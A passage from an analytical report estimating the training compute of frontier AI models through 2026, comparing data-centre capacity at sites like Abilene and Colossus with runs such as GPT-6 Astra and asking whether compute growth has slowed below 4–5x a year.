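These comparisons treat each site as one machine, which it may not be. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, still called Colossus the largest fully operational cluster outside Google whose chips could all work together in September, although Epoch had by then counted more computing power at New Carlisle. A single run may therefore have less capacity available than the table suggests.

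### A tenfold gap since 2019

The gap is older than the current generation of sites. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to early 2025, the leading company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed. They calculated the required speed by dividing each run's compute by its duration and by an assumed utilisation of 40%. They also moved each model's date back by the length of its run, to compare it with the clusters that existed when training began.

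Part of that gap comes from number formats. Pilz and colleagues took each cluster's highest speed in any common format, which for an H100 means FP8, while many of the runs used BF16. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, ran on 32,000 GPUs at 390 trillion FLOP/s each, which by their method required a cluster with a peak of 3.1e19 FLOP/s. In March 2025, Colossus had 13 times that speed in FP8 and 6 times in BF16. Measured in BF16, the gap before 2025 was probably closer to the 5–6x in the table above than to 10x.

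They also found that clusters and runs grew at similar rates. The ten leading supercomputers, including those owned by governments, became 2.5x faster each year in 16-bit formats, with a 90% interval of 2.4–2.7x. The number of chips and the speed of each chip contributed about equally, each growing 1.6x a year. The speed of company clusters alone, measured in the fastest format, grew 3.0x a year, while the speed that the largest runs needed grew 3.4x. This difference is not statistically significant, though if it were real it would have halved the gap between clusters and runs in six years. Multiplying 3.0x by the 1.4x yearly growth in the length of runs gives 4.2x, which matches the growth in training compute that Epoch measured directly.

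Training compute could grow 4–5x a year for six years while the largest runs used only a fraction of the largest clusters. Large unused capacity in 2026 therefore does not by itself show that this growth has slowed.

The tenfold figure is quite uncertain. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest runs. Clusters missing from the data would make the true gap larger. When a developer had not disclosed the length of a run, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from the general trend. If the run was shorter than that estimate, it needed a faster cluster than they calculated.

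### From a working cluster to a released model

A new cluster affects the record of training runs only after a model trained on it is released. Colossus came online at the start of September 2024, and xAI released Grok 3 just five and a half months later. OpenAI took longer with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that run probably started in May 2024 and ended in September, five months before the release. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after its training ended.

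If the largest site doubles in capacity every seven months, a lag of L months multiplies the apparent gap by 2^(L/7). That factor is 1.7 for Grok 3, with a lag of five and a half months, and 2.4 for GPT-4.5, which took nine months from the start of training to release. A company could fill the largest site on the day it opened and still seem, when its model came out, to be using only half of what was then the largest site.

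The same Epoch estimate gives the best public account of GPT-4.5's hardware. Epoch had more evidence about the cluster than about the total FLOP, so it estimated compute from the hardware, using satellite images of Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The geometric means of those ranges, at 40% utilisation, give 2.6e26 FLOP, which is close to the 2e26 suggested by OpenAI's references to a tenfold increase over GPT-4.

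Chips also take time to ship and install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to start work, and 12 million if they take two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Epoch's counts of operating sites already allow for this delay, so it doesn't explain the ratios in the table. But because of the delay, announced chip purchases are well above the number of chips available for training at the time.

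### Abilene, two buildings at a time

Companies announce a site at its final size but open it in stages. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates each stage of OpenAI's main site in Texas from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. The last column shows what 90 days at 40% utilisation would produce:

| Date | Buildings operating | H100-equivalents | 90 days of training |
|---|---|---|---|
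| September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 3.9e26 FLOP |
| December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 7.8e26 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 1.6e27 |
| September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 2.4e27 |
| November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | 3.1e27 |

Epoch inferred some of these dates. It assumed that the last two buildings would take as long to finish as an earlier one had, and its latest satellite image dates from July. The September figure is firmer because Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors it had delivered six of the eight buildings.

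GPT-6 Astra's reported 100,000 GPUs fit the second row, because two buildings hold about 50,000 GB200s each. Those two buildings were the only ones operating at the site between late December 2025 and late May 2026. The planned site has eight buildings, which would hold the 400,000 GPUs that Nvidia's Jensen Huang mentioned.

Neither Huang nor Greg Brockman named the training site in the remarks that PC Gamer quotes, so Astra may have trained elsewhere. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a user of two larger Microsoft sites, Fairwater Atlanta (370,000 H100-equivalents from October 2025) and Fairwater Wisconsin (450,000 from April 2026). But if OpenAI trained Astra at Abilene and began before late May, it used every chip that was ready, and the construction schedule explains the entire fourfold difference between the run and the finished site.

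### Failures, and runs across several sites

Larger clusters break down more often. Llama 3's training run on 16,384 H100s had a hardware failure about every three hours, which reduced utilisation by only 1%. If each chip is equally reliable and each failure wastes the same amount of time, a run on 100,000 chips stops every half hour and loses about 6%. On 400,000 chips, it stops every seven minutes and loses about a quarter. Developers can reduce the loss by restarting faster or by letting the rest of the cluster continue, so a quarter is a pessimistic estimate. Even a loss that large would explain little of a sixfold gap.

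Developers lose much more computing time when a whole run fails than when part of one does. An abandoned run can occupy a cluster for months without producing a known model. Outsiders can't tell how much capacity developers lost this way, even at OpenAI, which reportedly had pretraining problems.

Splitting a run across several sites avoids the limits of any single site. In the simplest method, data parallelism, each site has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. The sites exchange and combine the corrections they have calculated, then update every copy before the next batch. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tried it with a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

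Epoch AI estimated the delay and network cost for a hypothetical training run across 23 sites, with a combined 10 GW of power and 4,800 km of optical fibre linking them. Each batch would contain 1.1 billion tokens and take almost 5 seconds to process. Exchanging the corrections between sites would add about 0.2 seconds to each batch, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

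Engineering difficulty explains better than cost why companies keep a training run at one site. Every link between sites is another thing that can fail, and saving and restoring the state of the run becomes more complicated, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.5. Permits for long fibre routes also take time. Epoch expects companies to keep preferring single campuses until they can't get enough power for them.

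Reinforcement learning is easier than pretraining to spread across separate sites, because the sites can generate a model's attempts with little communication. A developer that has moved much of its compute to reinforcement learning has less need for one giant cluster and more reason to use whatever chips are available.

### What else the chips were doing

A single site holds only part of a company's computing power. For the five leading developers, Epoch AI published estimates in September 2026 of how much each was using at the end of 2025. The table sets them beside the largest site that Epoch's data centre records list for each company at that time:

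| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Largest site | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 (shared with Microsoft) | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | New Albany, 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Temple, 170,000 | 17% |
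| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, 280,000 each | 46% |

All of these totals include research, training and serving. Epoch AI breaks down the total only for OpenAI, and it doesn't separate research from training. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half to serving users. In 2024, the share for research and training was about 74%, based on Epoch's estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on them and $1.8 billion on serving. These figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers.

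Within research and training, the final runs behind released models account for a small part. The 10–23% range that Denain and Wu found comes from three companies, two of which, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026:

| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
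|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Companies pay for a model's compute months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each bill with the models released in a period one quarter later. For most models, they converted training compute to chip-hours and then to dollars. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different utilisations and rental prices to see how much the result varied.

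At the middle of Epoch's ranges for cluster size, run length and price per chip-hour, the GPT-4.5 run cost about $390 million, or roughly four fifths of OpenAI's total spending on final runs. OpenAI's 9.6% share therefore depends heavily on one model. MiniMax's share similarly depends on one product line, falling from 22.6% to 12.2% without the Hailuo video models.

Outside final training runs, companies spent money on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. Final runs' share of spending understates their share of operations, because chips sit idle more during experiments, both between jobs and while researchers look for bugs. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs, the 9.6% of spending that OpenAI devoted to final runs would be about 18% of the FLOP.

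Astra's final training run probably took an even smaller share of OpenAI's research compute budget. The equivalent of 250,000 H100s running for 90 days is 540 million chip-hours, or about $1.1 billion at $2 an hour. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research and training, as in 2025, the run would account for about 4% of that $25 billion. The share could differ if the run was longer or the split has changed, but these assumptions would have to be far off for it to reach a fifth.

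Companies also rent out chips they could use for training. SpaceX agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, SpaceX would receive up to $3.7 billion over 90 days, more than seven times what Epoch estimates Grok 4 cost to train. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of the newer site alongside SpaceX's own AI division. The size of the world's largest site is therefore a poor guide to how large a training run its owner can do, because other companies use part of the site.

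### How much was choice

In November 2026, Colossus 2 had 5.9 times the peak speed of the 100,000 GPUs behind Astra. Epoch's records of sites make it possible to divide that factor into steps. The division assumes that OpenAI started the run in April 2026, the month of Astra's knowledge cutoff:

| Site or cluster | H100-equivalents | Reduction from the row above | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
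| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,475,000 | | |
| New Carlisle, the largest site in April 2026 | 690,000 | 2.1x | Sites grew while OpenAI trained and tested Astra |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest that OpenAI used in April | 450,000 | 1.5x | Other companies used the largest site |
| Astra's cluster | 250,000 | 1.8x | OpenAI's own allocation, Microsoft's share of the site, or construction at Abilene |

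On a logarithmic scale, the first two steps make up about two thirds of the gap, or almost four fifths if the run started in January instead. OpenAI could do little about either. Only the last step might have been a free choice, and that step disappears if OpenAI had to use Abilene. Most of the 2026 gap therefore seems to come from constraints OpenAI faced.

OpenAI could have afforded a run four times as large as Astra's. Running the finished Abilene site for 90 days would cost about $4.4 billion at the same $2 an hour, or 18% of the research half of OpenAI's 2026 budget, which is within the 10–23% that Denain and Wu found. But the buildings weren't ready. The alternative was to link Abilene with a Fairwater site, which would have been cheap compared with the sites themselves but would have added a difficult engineering problem to what was already OpenAI's largest run.

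The 2025 gap looks more like a choice. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 150,000 H100-equivalents at another Microsoft site, Project Osmium, by March 2025. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, those chips could have done 4.6e26 FLOP, finishing two months before GPT-5's release in August. That much compute is about twice the most likely figure for GPT-4.5 and ten times the 4.5e25 FLOP that rumours about GPT-5's size imply for its pretraining. Unless OpenAI tried a large run there that failed, GPT-5 was small because OpenAI chose to use its chips in other ways, perhaps for experiments or for serving users. Reinforcement learning also offered larger gains for less compute at the time.

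## The estimated runs compared with the trend line

One way to test whether growth in training compute slowed is to extend the trend from a model whose compute outsiders know fairly well and see where later runs fall. Idle capacity at the largest sites can't show this. GPT-4 is a natural starting point because it was the largest known run when OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP.

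### Extending the line from GPT-4

Grok 3 came out 1.93 years after GPT-4. By then, the trend line had reached 2.1e25 × 4^1.93, or 3.1e26 FLOP, at 4x growth a year, and 4.7e26 FLOP at 5x. The gap widens with time, and by early December 2026 the line reaches 3.7e27 FLOP at 4x and 8.4e27 FLOP at 5x.

At 5x growth a year, the trend line passes 1e27 FLOP in August 2025. At 4x, it does so in late December 2025. Transformer calculated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier GPT versions, which matches the 5x line for that month.

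The table compares the main estimates with the trend line on each model's release date. The last column gives each estimate as a percentage of the line, first for 5x and then for 4x yearly growth.

| Model | Release | Estimate (range), FLOP | Method | Line, 4x–5x | Share of line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 (2.3e25–1.1e26) | Test scores and hardware | 5.8e25–6.8e25 | 73–86% |
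| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8e25 (1.7e25–8.4e25) | Test scores | 1.1e26–1.4e26 | 28–36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 (3.8e25–4.1e25) | Parameters and tokens | 1.4e26–1.9e26 | 20–27% |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.1e26 (2.8e26–4.6e26) | Chips and time | 3.1e26–4.7e26 | 66–101% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4e25 (1.1e25–1.0e26) | Cost | 3.1e26–4.9e26 | 7–11% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2e26 (1e26–4e26) | Hardware and staff remarks | 3.2e26–4.9e26 | 41–63% |
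| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (announced) | 5.2e25 (3.8e25–6.9e25) | Parameters and tokens | 3.7e26–5.8e26 | 9–14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 (5e25–2e26) | Comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4e26–7.1e26 | 21–34% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 (3.5e26–9.2e26) | Chips and time | 5.2e26–8.8e26 | 57–95% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4.5e25, pretraining only | Rumoured size, assumed data | 5.9e26–1.0e27 | 4–8% |
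| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 6.2e26 (3.6e26–1.3e27) | Assumed power and time | 1.9e27–3.9e27 | 16–33% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 7.8e26 (2.6e26–2.1e27) | Chips and time | 2.6e27–5.6e27 | 14–30% |

The Mythos 5 figure used here assumes 40% of BF16 peak, to make it comparable with Astra's. The usual outside estimate of 1.3e27 assumes 40% of FP8 peak. Under the BF16 assumption, Astra is slightly larger.

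### The largest known run

Grok 3 was on the trend line, since the lower estimate of its compute matches growth of 4x a year from GPT-4 and Epoch's higher estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP matches 5x almost exactly. Five months later, Grok 4 was 5% below the 4x line, which is well within the error of the estimate. Grok 4 may not have been a separate run, since xAI probably built it on Grok 3's base model.

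OpenAI released Astra fourteen months later. At 7.8e26 FLOP, Astra used only 1.6 times as much compute as Grok 4, while the trend line had risen fivefold even at 4x a year. The line reached Astra's size in October 2025 at 4x growth and in June 2025 at 5x, so the largest known run had fallen 10 to 15 months behind.

Reaching even the lower edge of the line, 2.6e27 FLOP, would have taken an extreme run. On 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, it would take 300 days at 40% of BF16 peak, or 120 days at 100% of BF16 peak (half of FP8 peak). According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. If that site was Abilene, its buildings held about 100,000 GPUs between late December 2025 and late May 2026. Running those GPUs at 40% of BF16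 peak from late December until the day of Astra's release would have produced 2.2e27 FLOP and left no time for testing. OpenAI could have reached the line only by also using the buildings that opened in late May, which fits poorly with the figure of about 100,000 GPUs that PC Gamer quoted from Jensen Huang.

Comparing Astra with GPT-4 factor by factor shows where the shortfall comes from:

| Factor | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra, central case | Growth per year | Epoch's trend since 2018 |
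|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 25,000 | 100,000 | 1.5x | 1.69x |
| BF16 speed of each chip (FLOP/s) | 3.1e14 | 2.5e15 | 1.8x | 1.41x |
| Length of run | 90–100 days | 90 days (assumed) | 1.0x | 1.53x |
| Share of peak speed used | 31–35% | 40% (assumed) | 1.1x | not measured |

The number of chips and their speed together grew 2.7x a year, slightly faster than the 2.4x in Epoch's trend, so the whole shortfall comes from the length of the run. This assumes that Astra took about 90 days, but what outsiders know of other large runs supports that assumption. In its projection of model counts, Epoch AI took 100 days as typical of the largest runs, citing GPT-4 and Grok 3, which came out almost two years apart.

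Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for frontier language models as a group grew 1.4x per year. If GPT-4's successors had followed that trend, the run for a model released in September 2026 would have lasted about ten months, longer than the economic limit of about nine. Record-setting runs seem to have stopped getting longer well before that limit, perhaps because a company that trains for ten months risks releasing its model after a competitor releases a better one.

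Gemini 3, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 have no compute estimates, and any of them may be larger than the largest known run. The gap between the trend line and the true largest run may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. A model released in early December 2026 would need 3.7e27 FLOP of training compute to be back on the 4x line. That is about four fifths of what SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

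### The flagship models

The gap with the trend line opened earlier and is wider for the models that most people used. Epoch AI found that most leading models stayed under three times GPT-4's compute for two and a half years, which corresponds to growth of under 1.6x a year. Over that period, the trend line would have risen 32-fold at 4x a year and 56-fold at 5x.

Epoch explains the difference by noting that the models with the most compute are often not the best. One example it gives is Llama 4 Behemoth, which it says exceeded the threefold limit without clearly beating other companies' best models. But Epoch itself estimates that Behemoth used only 2.5 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch classifies its other examples correctly relative to the limit, although OpenAI's o3 has no published compute estimate, so including it is a judgement. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are better examples of large runs that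 smaller models soon matched or overtook.

OpenAI's flagship models fell furthest below the trend line with GPT-5. If the rumours about its size are right and it trained on 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining used 4–8% of the trend-line compute. Reinforcement learning would raise that share by an unknown amount. Astra, released 13 months later, used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-5's pretraining and reached 14–30% of the trend line.

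Epoch had predicted this return to larger runs but warned that it might not last long. For now, OpenAI's runs are growing again, but they have not made up for the years when its flagships barely grew. The prediction errors of its base models, which are measured independently of any compute estimate, fit this pattern because they began to fall steeply only in 2026.

Astra, OpenAI's flagship in 2026, was well below the trend line. In the central case it was also the largest known run, so tracking OpenAI's flagships and tracking the largest known runs gave the same result for the first time since GPT-4.

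### How much the assumptions matter

The verdict on Grok 4 changes with almost every assumption, and the verdict on Astra hardly changes at all. The table gives each model's compute as a share of the 4x line, the easier of the two to reach:

| Assumption | Grok 4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 95% | 30% |
| The line starts from GPT-3 instead of GPT-4 | 139% | 44% |
| GPT-4 took 1.3e25 FLOP | 154% | 49% |
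| Chips reach 40% of BF16 peak | 67% | 30% |
| Chips reach 50% of BF16 peak (25% of FP8) | 83% | 38% |
| Chips reach 40% of FP8 peak | 133% | 60% |
| Reinforcement learning takes half the chip time | 67–126% | 19% |

Starting the trend line at GPT-3 instead of GPT-4 tests whether GPT-4 was unusually large for its time. Epoch AI puts GPT-3 at 3e23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4.5x a year from there gives 2.0e25 FLOP in March 2023, almost exactly the estimate for GPT-4. The choice of starting model therefore hardly changes the middle of the projected range, but starting at GPT-3 widens the range because differences in the yearly rate compound over more years. By September 2026, the line from GPT-3 reaches 1.8e27 FLOP at 4x a year and 7.2e27 FLOP at 5x.

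A line fitted to many models would probably be lower than either of these. Epoch fits its trend to the five or ten largest models at each date, so the line runs through the middle of that group and the largest model is normally above it. A new record that only matched the line would therefore be weak by historical standards.

GPT-4's compute is uncertain too. If its chips reached 20% utilisation, instead of the 31–35% that Epoch's estimate implies, its training took 1.3e25 FLOP. That would lower the whole trend line by more than a third and put Grok 4 well above the level implied by 4x yearly growth.

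A run's estimated compute depends mainly on the product of the number format's peak speed and the utilisation. Epoch AI's model-count projection starts from a speed per H100 that could mean 16-bit training at 50% of peak or 8-bit training at 25%. Both come to about 495 trillion FLOP/s, a quarter more than Meta got with Behemoth. At the equivalent speed on Blackwell chips, Astra's 90-day run would have taken 9.7e26 FLOP. Even at 40% of 8-bit peak, twice Behemoth's utilisation, the run would be at 60% of the trend line.

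If only pretraining is counted, the estimate for Grok 4 is the same as for Grok 3, 3.1e26 to 4.6e26 FLOP, which is 59–88% of the 4x line five months later. If reinforcement learning took as many operations as pretraining, the total would double and Grok 4 would be above the 4x line. For Astra, spending more of the same 90 days on reinforcement learning lowers the total, because the chips do fewer operations an hour during it.

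Astra comes close to the 4x line only if two assumptions are both favourable. If GPT-4 took 1.3e25 FLOP and Astra's chips reached 40% of FP8 peak, Astra would be at 97% of that line. No combination in the table puts it on the 5x line.

Dating the models by when training ended would put the later runs lower relative to the trend line. GPT-4 came out seven months after its training ended, while xAI released Grok 3 soon after training it. If Grok 3's training ended in January 2025, 29 months after GPT-4's, the trend line would be at 6.0e26 to 1.0e27 FLOP by then, above both estimates for Grok 3. Grok 3's position on the trend therefore depends partly on how quickly xAI released it.

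### The growth rate the estimates imply

The estimates imply the following yearly growth rates. The ranges come from the uncertainty in the later model's compute, with the earlier model held at its central estimate:

| Comparison | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Grok 3 | 4.0x | 3.8–4.9x |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 3.9x | 3.4–5.1x |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 2.8x | 2.1–3.8x |
| Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra | 1.5x | decline to 3.5x |
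| GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra | 3.7x | 2.3–5.7x |

Up to mid-2025, the compute of the largest known run grew at a rate consistent with 4–5x a year, though nearer the lower end. From GPT-4 to Astra, growth was below 4x a year across the whole range of estimates for Astra. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of compute for the five record holders in these comparisons (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Grok 3, Grok 4 and Astra) gives 3.0x a year, or 2.3x to 3.9x across that range. Five points are very few for a regression, and one run of 3e27 FLOP that outsiders have missed would bring the trend back to about 4x.

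The last row compares two OpenAI flagships, and its fairly high growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. GPT-4o used only a little more compute than GPT-4, which came out 14 months earlier, so growth measured from GPT-4o includes catching up to the trend.

Nobody seems to have refitted the trend to include the 2026 models. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, covered the growth of total 8-bit computing capacity (2.6x in a year) but not the growth of training compute. If the central estimates are right, the compute used in the largest training run to date grew more slowly than the supply of chips between Grok 4 and Astra.

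A refit might not show a slowdown at first, because one low point has little effect on a long series. Epoch's earlier fit to 42 language models gave growth of 4.8x a year. If those models were spread evenly from 2020 to mid-2025, adding Astra at a quarter of the compute predicted by the fitted line would lower the rate only to about 4.6x. A slowdown of this size would show up only with several such models or a fit that allows the slope to change in 2025.

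### Fewer models above 1e26 FLOP than projected

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would pass various compute thresholds. It assumed that the largest run's compute would keep growing 4.6x a year and that the compute of other models, relative to the largest, would be distributed as in the past. The median projection was about 10 models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. For the start of 2027, a conservative scenario gave about 10 and an aggressive one about 80.

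The count of runs above 1e26 FLOP so far is much lower. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP includes only two above 1e26, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, but the list stops in mid-2025. Epoch's other data add GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Mythos 5 and Astra bring the total to six, since even the lowest estimate for each is above 1e26. The total falls to five if Grok 3 and Grok 4 are counted as one run.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Muse Spark and Grok 4.5 may also belong on the list, because their developers had enough chips for a run of this size. If each of the eight came from a new run above 1e26, the total would be 14, about half of the median projection. Some probably share a base model or used less compute. Chinese companies may have passed the threshold too, but none of their models has an estimate that high.

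The low count relative to the projection reflects developers' secrecy as well as the size of the runs, because Epoch projected only notable models whose compute it could estimate. Secrecy affects the higher thresholds less, because fewer companies could reach them. Epoch expected the first models above 1e27 FLOP about a year after the first above 1e26, which would have been early 2026. Mythos 5 reaches 1e27 only under the generous assumption about FP8, and Astra does so in 6 of the 15 combinations of run length and utilisation considered.

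The actual numbers look most like the conservative scenario, but for a different reason. That scenario assumed that investment would level off once the clusters then under construction, at around $10 billion each, were complete. Instead, companies went on to build much larger sites and used them for several projects and customers at once.
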